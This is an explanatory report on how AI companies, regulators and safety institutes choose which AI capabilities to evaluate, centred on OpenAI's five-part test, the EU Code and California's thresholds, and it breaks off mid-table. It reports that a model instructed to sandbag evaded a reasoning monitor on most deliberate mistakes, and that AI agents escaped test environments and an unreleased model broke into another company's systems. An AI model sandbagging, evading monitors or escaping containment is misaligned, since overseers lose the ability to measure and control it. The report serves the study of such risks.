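# How regulators and evaluators choose which AI capabilities to scrutinise, and whether they track the most harmful ones

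## Who decides which AI capabilities get scrutinised?

People can use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks, from drafting a contract or tutoring a child to writing software or planning a chemical synthesis. Some of these uses could do serious harm. Governments, AI companies and outside testers examine models to find out which, but they have limited time, few experts and in many cases no legal right to inspect a model, so they have to choose which capabilities to examine. A handful get dedicated tests and conditions on release, while many others get a brief mention in a policy document or no attention at all.

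This problem was less acute with older AI systems. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out that because a credit-scoring program does one job, an evaluator knows what to measure and what inputs the program will meet, and can expect a second evaluator to get the same result. A general-purpose model has no built-in task, so its evaluator has none of these advantages. The same model can write children's stories, where the worry is unsuitable content, and computer code, where the worry is security holes. Rules for the model as a whole have to rest on the few things its uses share, such as the amount of computation used in training, and Wang and colleagues argue that such rules are broad but shallow. They would rather regulate uses and impacts, though someone would still have to choose which uses to regulate.

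### Capability, propensity, risk and harm

A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not it tends to do it. For example, a briefing from the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described AI that can find previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own, write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) and run complex cyber operations with little human input. A capability evaluation tests whether a given model can do such things. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) limit the term to tests of what a system can and cannot do, excluding impact evaluations, which measure what happens to people once the system is in use.

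Propensity is what a system tends to do in given circumstances. Of two models equally able to break into a server, one may never try unless a user tells it to, while the other may do it during an awkward task because that is the quickest way to finish. A test that instructs a model to attack something reveals its capability but provides almost no evidence about its propensity.

Harm is damage that someone suffers, such as a hospital losing access to its patient records. Risk combines the size of a possible harm with its probability, and multiplying the two gives the expected harm. This depends on a model's capability, but also on who has access to the model, how well the target is defended and how fast engineers patch the flaw. Defenders can use the same capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), treats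 advanced cyber capabilities as a national security concern, but also directs the US Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates the patches. A high score on a hacking test is therefore not enough to predict how much harm will follow, or even whether attackers will benefit more than defenders.

Finally, salience is how readily a risk comes to mind for the public and officials. It can change without any change in the risk itself. For example, a widely reported break-in makes hacking salient overnight, even though the models have not become any better at it. But the break-in may also be evidence that people had underestimated the risk, so a rise in attention afterwards is not necessarily an overreaction.

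### Who can compel and who can only ask

Legislators can turn almost any concern into a legal duty. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). The paper sorts the harms lawmakers might address into six groups: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic damage from automation, security threats and psychological harm. States have done much more about some of these than others. Nearly all states prohibit intimate deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or video of real people) made without consent, and over half restrict deceptive AI campaign material or require disclaimers on it. Many states have only recently convened advisory groups on the economic effects of automation.

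The most important regulator of general-purpose models is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the companies that provide these models. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the company to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for withholding information or access.

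The AI Office has so far used these powers gently. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* says that informal "technical compliance dialogues" are still the office's first choice. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. According to Mondaq, one batch covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data.

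Staffing limits what the office can examine. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) as small, and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. The law also limits what the office can examine, but how far is disputed. After AI agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, Hardwareluxx reported in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that specialists doubted whether the Act covers tests carried out before a model is on the market, while a Commission official said it can apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The dispute matters because a company's most capable model may be one it has not released.

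Government institutes have much more expertise than authority. The UK's AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a ministry, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release. Its research includes cyber misuse, safeguards, AI autonomy and AI's influence on people's views. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

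Anthropic could choose whether to give that access. In July, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said the UK's AI Security Institute had world-class technical capacity but relied on voluntary cooperation and was disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group wanted a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release. In August, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

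The American counterpart is weaker on most counts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* arrives at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan. In November the center had no permanent head, and former officials said that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. It had also stopped publishing its research, which Senator Ted Budd had already asked it to resume in a June letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Unless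 the center publishes its research, outsiders have little means of judging whether it tests the right capabilities.

AI companies choose first. Before outsiders know a model exists, its developer decides what to test, what to publish about the results and whether to release it. Several companies have a safety framework, a document stating which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In 2026 some leading companies also signed a voluntary Joint Commitment with the White House, promising internal controls, a team to run them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts each company's freedom to pick its own auditor as an advantage, though a sceptic would count it as the main weakness. The paper also notes that a public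 promise might give the Federal Trade Commission grounds to act against a company that breaks it.

Independent evaluators, such as universities, non-profit groups like METR and commercial testing firms, can only ask developers for access, so they see only what a developer agrees to show them or what any customer can use. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that they also lack the capacity and the security clearances to stand in for government reviewers, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They can, however, build tests that others then adopt. Scale AI, a private company, worked with CAISSI on a benchmark (a standardised test) of 600 questions about chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful applications, which FedScoop described in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

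### The ladder of scrutiny

Scrutiny means more than being talked about. It is attention with consequences, and it comes in degrees, which one can picture as the rungs of a ladder:

1. Named: a law, a policy or a company's framework lists the capability as a concern.
2. Tested: somebody measures it in actual models.
3. Given a threshold: somebody fixes the result at which the capability counts as dangerous.
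4. Tied to a consequence: a model that has the capability, or crosses the threshold, obliges someone to add safeguards, delay a release, withdraw the product or pay a fine.

In US federal policy, finding software flaws has reached three of the four rungs, but not the last. Executive Order 14409 provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level makes a model a "covered frontier model". (A frontier model is, loosely, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time; legal definitions vary.) A developer may give the government up to 30 days' access before sharing the model with other trusted partners, or may decline. The order's text in the Federal Register includes an express statement that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. The administration finished the voluntary framework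 in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

A bill that Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November would, according to MeriTalk's summary, require developers to submit covered models to the NSA for review before release. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would cover serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. The bill is in committee.

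Dual-use chemistry illustrates the gap between the second and third rungs. Scale ran its benchmark on roughly 30 models, which generally answered about half of the questions correctly; the best scored about 67 percent. When the models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they still answered it in most cases. These measurements are informative, but a score of 67 percent triggers no action until somebody decides what score is too high. Much of the UK institute's work is in a similar position. It can study how AI influences people's views, but a company or a regulator has to act on the findings.

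Lawmakers can also ban a capability without requiring officials to measure how good a system is at it. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a provider that neglects the systemic risks of a frontier model. A complaint that officials ignore some capability, or are obsessed with it, can therefore be true at one level of scrutiny and false at another.

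### Three senses of "visible"

People often suspect that regulators look hardest at whatever is most visible. The word covers at least three different properties, and they come apart.

A capability can be visible in three senses. The first is that the public has seen it at work. Curl and Rozenshtein recall the fake photograph of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which showed millions of people in 2023 what image generators could do. The second is that an evaluator can measure it, and the third is that one can identify the people it has hurt.

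Intimate deepfakes are visible in the first and third senses because the images circulate and the person in them is identifiable and can complain to an authority or go to court. Help with dangerous chemistry is close to the reverse. An evaluator can put 600 questions to a model and count the answers, but most people have never watched a model give such help, and no one is harmed in a test. With biased hiring software, an auditor who has data on thousands of applicants can show that a system disadvantages one group, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether bias was the cause.

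The ability to find software flaws falls somewhere in between. Benchmarks measure it, news reports have made it familiar, and a company that suffers a break-in is an identifiable victim. But the company may never learn whether the intruder found the flaw with an AI model or by hand, so AI's role can stay unclear even when the harm is obvious. An evaluator's results may also be visible to very few people. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a legislator without clearance can learn little more about how models score on it than a newspaper reader can.

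These properties probably influence different decision-makers. Legislators answer to voters, who react to what they have seen; institutes and companies can set thresholds only for what they can measure; and courts need a claimant. None of these properties shows how harmful a capability is. A slow shift in what people believe, after months of conversation with a chatbot, could lack all three, because there would be no single event to report, no easy way to test for it outside a long experiment, and nobody who knows that it happened to them. The harm might be grave or negligible, and the fact that it is hard to see is not evidence for either.

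## What criteria do companies and regulators say they use?

The most explicit criteria are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the safety framework of the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI calls the capabilities at the top of its list Tracked Categories. It measures them before every covered release and prepares safeguards in advance. To qualify, a capability must create a risk that passes five tests:

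1. Plausible: one can trace a chain of causes from the AI capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations whose results closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
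5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

Applying these tests is quite different from ranking capabilities by expected harm. Only the severity test sets a minimum size of harm, and none of the tests measures how probable the harm is, beyond requiring a plausible pathway to it. A pathway with a one-in-ten chance of ending in disaster and one with a one-in-ten-thousand chance could both count as plausible. The measurability test depends on what evaluators know how to measure, not on harm.

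The tests also leave room for judgement. OpenAI begins with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, using its own research and, where appropriate, advice from outside experts, the US government and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If it finds a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to monitor the capability. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, approves the threat models (descriptions of how the harm would happen) and recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

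OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, while a model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented one. In biology, for example, a High model gives a novice meaningful help with creating a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human intervention. OpenAI generally requires safeguards to be in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

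Even listed capabilities aren't always tested separately. OpenAI prioritises biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for chemical capabilities too, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

Below the tracked list are five Research Categories, for which OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better tests:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
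- sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test
- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological assistance

Some of the capabilities that OpenAI lists but does not track need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others may do no direct damage but could weaken the protections against the tracked risks. Nuclear assistance is the most striking capability on the list, since a nuclear weapon would easily meet the framework's severity threshold. OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025, explaining that evaluators cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that anyone building a weapon would also face physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. At the same time, OpenAI removed persuasion, which it had also tracked, from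 the framework altogether.

### Which version is current?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would change the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite of OpenAI's main security document. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the new version would bring together the company's safeguards across training and deployment, and better reflect what future models can do and where they operate. The announcement was mostly about how OpenAI monitors, aligns and contains its models, and proposed no change to the five tests.

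OpenAI had published no replacement by early December, so the April 2025 version appears to still apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 17 November, has chapters on the same three Tracked Categories.

The ratings have had practical effects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and it restricted access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rated the same model High in biology and chemistry, but below High in self-improvement. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* pointed out that by November Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached High in self-improvement too, the first model OpenAI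 had released with that rating.

### Three capabilities put through the five tests

OpenAI's framework does not give a score for each test. The verdicts below come from applying the framework's wording to two capabilities on its tracked list and to large-scale fraud, which is not on the list.

| Test | Biological assistance | AI self-improvement | Large-scale fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Pass | Pass, by an indirect route | Pass |
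| Measurable | Pass, using proxies | Pass, using proxies | Partial |
| Severe | Pass | Pass, if disaster follows from faster research | Fail, unless one adds up many schemes |
| Net new | Pass for novices | Pass | Unclear |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Pass as irremediable | Mostly fail |

Biological assistance fits the tests best. The pathway to harm is easy to describe, since a model could coach someone with little training through laboratory work that used to require an expert. OpenAI estimates that a new agent as deadly and contagious as the worst known ones could kill millions, with few defences available. The net-new test is the hardest to meet, because states and skilled scientists could make biological weapons long before 2021. The risk passes because OpenAI also considers who could make them, and counts their use by a new kind of attacker as a new outcome.

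AI self-improvement meets the criteria less clearly. Faster AI research does not kill anyone directly. OpenAI worries that it could produce new capabilities and risks faster than people can detect and control them, so the severity depends on a second, unspecified disaster. OpenAI explained that it made self-improvement a separate category because the risk is plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable", and the harmful consequences are hard to predict. Self-improvement can be measured, though indirectly. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it is worth as much as giving each of the company's researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. According to thezvi, OpenAI's tests for GPT-6.2 Astra included finding out why experiments had failed and training a small language model faster.

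Fraud is clearly a plausible harm. Evaluators can test whether a model will write a convincing scam or help to run one, and OpenAI checks how its models respond to requests to commit fraud as part of its ordinary safety testing. Estimating total losses from these results is harder, because losses depend on how many criminals use the model and how well banks respond.

Fraud most clearly fails the severity test. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime of all kinds to the FBI in 2024, less than a tenth of $200 billion, the smallest sum one could reasonably call "hundreds of billions". Many victims never report their losses, and a worldwide total over several years could exceed $200 billion, but it would combine a great many separate crimes. It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether losses can be added up this way.

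It also doesn't settle whether AI fraud is net new. Confidence tricks are old, but aiming personalised ones at millions of people for almost nothing may not have been possible in 2021, and OpenAI's definition of net new mentions both scale and cost. A victim feels the loss at once, but society can respond to rising losses with refunds, blocked transfers and arrests. So someone who wanted fraud on the list could argue that it is net new and, less convincingly, that it is severe, but would struggle to argue that it is irremediable.

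### The EU starts from a longer list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires providers of models with systemic risk to identify risks in two ways.

One is an open search, in which the provider considers five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Examples range from major accidents to damage to mental health, privacy, the environment and democratic processes. The provider then has to work out which of these its model could cause on a systemic scale. It looks at the model's capabilities, such as long-term planning or automating AI research, and its propensities, including discriminatory bias and a tendency to make things up. It also considers the conditions of use,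 such as which tools the model can access and how many people use it.

The other way involves no choice. Every provider must assess four risks whatever its search turns up:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions

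The Code's first draft, in November 2024, had a longer list of six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the automated use of models for AI research. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a list of risks that providers could consider, and the final Code covers it only through the open search. Automated AI research became one of the capabilities to examine.

The legal argument for dropping discrimination is that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Small, old models can also discriminate against job applicants, and the Act has separate rules for hiring and credit systems. Civil-society groups objected that companies could now easily overlook fundamental rights. Their worry is reasonable, because a company that runs its own open-ended search for risks has little incentive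 to find more that it would then have to assess and reduce.

Speed and irreversibility also count in the Code, but they carry less weight than in OpenAI's framework. They are among the features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, but a slow or reversible harm can still qualify. Measurability also matters at a different stage. The Code lists four mandatory risks regardless of how well anyone can test for them, then requires the provider to define measurable risk levels, or to use other acceptance criteria if such levels don't suit the risk.

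A company that operates in Europe therefore works with two lists. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the European Code and California's law, but said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). The new document covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category in the Preparedness Framework.

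### How bad is bad enough?

California's severity threshold is much lower than OpenAI's. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

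OpenAI's threshold, on its lowest plausible reading, is 2,000 casualties or $200 billion in damage. That is about 40 times California's threshold for casualties and 200 times its threshold for damage. OpenAI's threshold works out to about $100 million per casualty, compared with about $20 million for California's, so purely economic harm qualifies less easily for OpenAI's list.

However, California's definition is narrower in other ways. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it. The statute also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than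 an AI model of this kind. This exclusion partly serves the same purpose as OpenAI's net-new test.

Fraud can qualify in California because theft includes theft by false pretence. An AI agent that swindled a bank out of $1.5 billion on its own initiative would count. If a thousand gangs each used a model to steal $1.5 million, the total would be the same, but the thefts would not count because people directed them and no single incident reached the minimum loss.

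Under the European Code, a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. The Code sets no numerical threshold, which gives regulators flexibility but makes companies less certain which risks qualify.

OpenAI says its high bar lets it give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. Anthropic used the same figures, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, as its example of catastrophe in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It also limited the term to devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

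### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Both companies start from scenarios of severe harm and ask which capabilities a model would need for them to occur. Neither has an equivalent of OpenAI's five-part test.

The third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, concentrates on help with chemical and biological weapons, the automation of research, and sabotage by models that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive systems. The risk of sabotage depends on a model's access as well as its skill, so a moderately capable model with wide access may be more worrying than a more capable one without it.

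That version set no formal threshold for hacking. Two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public because of its hacking abilities, though its scaling policy did not require this. A company's published list is therefore an imperfect guide to what it will act on. An unlisted concern is also easier to drop, since outsiders have no commitment to hold the company to.

Google DeepMind says in its Frontier Safety Framework that it analyses the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, they covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research, with a more exploratory approach to models that might use their reasoning to evade human control.

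Manipulation was on Google DeepMind's list five months after OpenAI took persuasion off its own. Both companies were looking for severe harm from frontier models and had access to much the same research. The difference suggests that when the evidence is inconclusive, the choice of capabilities depends a good deal on the criteria or the people applying them.

### What governments ask their institutes to examine

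The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. It also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

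This narrowed the British remit on bias, but the remit explicitly includes fraud, which does not fit OpenAI's criteria well. A government that already pays for police and courts has reason to care about ordinary crime even when no single case is catastrophic. The institute has also continued to study how AI influences people's views, a subject the word "security" does not obviously cover.

The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into CAISI (now CAISSI). The department told the centre to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre was also to assess foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors and malign foreign influence, and to guard against burdensome regulation of American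 technology abroad.

The last two tasks concern strategic competition more than how much harm a capability could cause. The centre might evaluate a Chinese model because it is Chinese, even if an American model with the same abilities is much more widely used. That can be a sensible use of a national security agency, but it makes the centre's choice of tests weak evidence of which capabilities are most dangerous.

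### The case for strict criteria, and the trouble with "measurable"

Without criteria, a list of AI risks tends to grow, because almost any capability can contribute to some harm. An institute or safety team that takes them all on will examine none of them well, since even one takes a lot of work to test. For a single set of 156 laboratory questions used in biological testing, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write out procedures they had used themselves, put the questions through independent review and paid for a comparison with 12 human experts.

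Testable criteria also make it possible to hold a company to its word. OpenAI set its cybersecurity thresholds in 2025, before it had a model that met the Critical one, so when Astra met it in 2026, the company could not easily claim that the level was harmless after all. Readers can also use the same thresholds to compare successive models, such as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on self-improvement, though comparing companies is much harder because each has its own thresholds. Critics can also challenge a company's reasoning when its criteria are published, for example by arguing that fraud at machine scale is net new. They can't do this when a company omits a risk without explanation.

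The measurability test is harder to defend as a requirement for tracking a capability. A capability may be hard to measure because it is harmless, because it is new, or because the relevant knowledge is secret, and only the first is a reason to worry less. Nuclear assistance lost its tracked status partly because of secrecy. The American phrase "demonstrable risks" has the same weakness if officials take it to mean risks that have already been demonstrated.

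Supporters of the test can reply that a threshold is useless if nobody can measure it. If OpenAI promised to add safeguards once a model became dangerously manipulative, but couldn't tell when that had happened, it could always decide that it hadn't. This is a good argument against setting a threshold too early, but not for putting less effort into capabilities that nobody can measure yet. Those may deserve more effort, because someone first has to work out how to test for them.

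Measurability is also a matter of degree, even for the tracked capabilities. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, on practical knowledge that scientists rarely write down, Astra scored 63 percent, or 90 percent if refusals count as successes. The threshold was 80 percent, so whether Astra reached it depended on how the company treated refusals. OpenAI admits that setting a threshold is difficult for three of its newest biology tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If proxies of this quality are good enough for biology, rough tests of manipulation or long-range autonomy may also be good enough to start with.

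Sandbagging makes the problem worse, because a model that hides its abilities could distort the measurements behind the tracked list. OpenAI instructed Astra to answer a set of questions about dangerous knowledge badly and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra was following instructions, the test shows its ability to sandbag rather than its tendency to do so. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

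The Research Categories are OpenAI's answer to the objection, and their value depends on whether OpenAI ever moves capabilities from them to the tracked list. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might make autonomous replication a Tracked Category, but nineteen months later the list had the same three entries.

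## Why did persuasion leave OpenAI's list and return?

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. By persuasion it meant convincing people to change their beliefs, or to act on them, through a fixed text or a conversation. Cost mattered as much as skill. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but a model could turn out anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. OpenAI graded models against human persuaders:

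- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or as a conversation with an ordinary person.
- High: as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and so able to affect elections dramatically.
- Critical: able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest.

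OpenAI said it would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored Critical. A High score for persuasion would have blocked a release, just as a High score for biological weapons would. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative, and the gap between Medium and High was very large. A model could out-argue every professional debater without being a "country-wide change agent", and OpenAI offered no test for that phrase.

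In April 2025, OpenAI removed the persuasion category, saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It didn't say which criteria they failed, but it pointed to its new definition of severe harm, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A stolen election doesn't clearly count as any of these, however likely it is. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and cited its work on standards and state laws for showing where content comes from. Such labels can help people recognise a fake photograph, but they are little use against a chatbot that openly makes a misleading argument.

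After the removal, OpenAI relied on its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In 2023 the persuasion category had included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving away access or information). The 2025 framework still mentions both, with social engineering under long-range autonomy and deception under undermining safeguards, which are Research Categories. But OpenAI no longer promised to grade its models' persuasiveness or to hold back a model that scored too high.

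Thirteen months later the risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The European rules are probably the reason, since the EU's Code of Practice requires every provider to assess harmful manipulation, while California's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention it.

OpenAI's new commitment is much weaker than the one it made in 2023. For each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates how severe and how probable the harm would be. For manipulation it has no tiers, and it says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It calls its approach "exploratory" because the area is so new, which is odd, because it had graded the same risk on a four-level scale more than two years earlier. It is also unclear how OpenAI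 would decide that a model is too manipulative to release, since its procedure for accepting a risk relies on reviewing the tiers.

OpenAI says it prefers to monitor models after release. This makes some sense for influence operations, in which a government or group tries to sway the public while hiding its identity. A test before release can show that a model writes convincing posts, but not whether anyone will spread them through fake accounts. Monitoring might catch those accounts, but it starts only once people are using the model, and no developer can monitor a model that people have downloaded and run themselves.

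### Maynard's four filters

Andrew Maynard, an academic who studies risk, treats this history as an example of a wider pattern in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026). He compared safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Many companies now keep more than one account of what could go wrong: one that they choose to write, and one that they write because of the law. Maynard calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and the risks regulators select for it the "safety differential". An "orphan risk" is an important one that falls outside the frameworks companies have built. (He developed the paper with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the four companies, and then rewrote it himself.)

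Maynard infers that a risk stays in a framework that a company writes for itself only if it passes four filters: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive disadvantage. OpenAI openly uses measurability and severity as criteria. It has never said it leaves out a risk because outsiders couldn't check its work, or because managing the risk would put it behind its rivals.

The safety differential is a useful idea, and OpenAI's two documents illustrate it well. Maynard notes that regulators' influence over the list changed between April 2025 and May 2026, while there is little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more probable. The evidence for the filters is weaker, because it comes from only four companies and they don't work independently. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria and that some of its reporting follows Anthropic's.

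The filter is also inferred from documents, which don't show OpenAI's motive for adopting it. OpenAI may have settled on its definition of severe harm for good reasons and then found that persuasion fell outside it, or it may have wanted to drop persuasion and chosen a definition that excluded it. The published text would be the same in both cases, and only internal records or testimony could show which explanation is right.

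Competitive disadvantage is the least convincing of the four explanations. OpenAI kept cybersecurity on its list and then delayed parts of its Astra model's release because of it, while rivals were releasing models. If OpenAI removed capabilities from the list to avoid falling behind rivals, cybersecurity would have been a good candidate.

Google DeepMind's framework is also hard to reconcile with the other filters. It includes a threshold for manipulation, which applies to models that could substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. DeepMind wrote that list itself, although the EU's Code, published two months earlier, may have influenced the choice. So a company can include manipulation in a framework about severe harm if it wants to.

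Anthropic sets no threshold for manipulation, though its models are persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven models from four developers in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

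Anthropic's position is closer to the norm than Google DeepMind's. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that evaluations by companies and the American and British institutes focus mainly on biological, chemical and cyber risks.

### How persuasive are the models?

Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute helped run the most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a model or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers assigned conversation partners at random. A control group chatted with a model about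 a non-political topic.

The human experts had a lot of help. The debaters chose the policies themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They still lost:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
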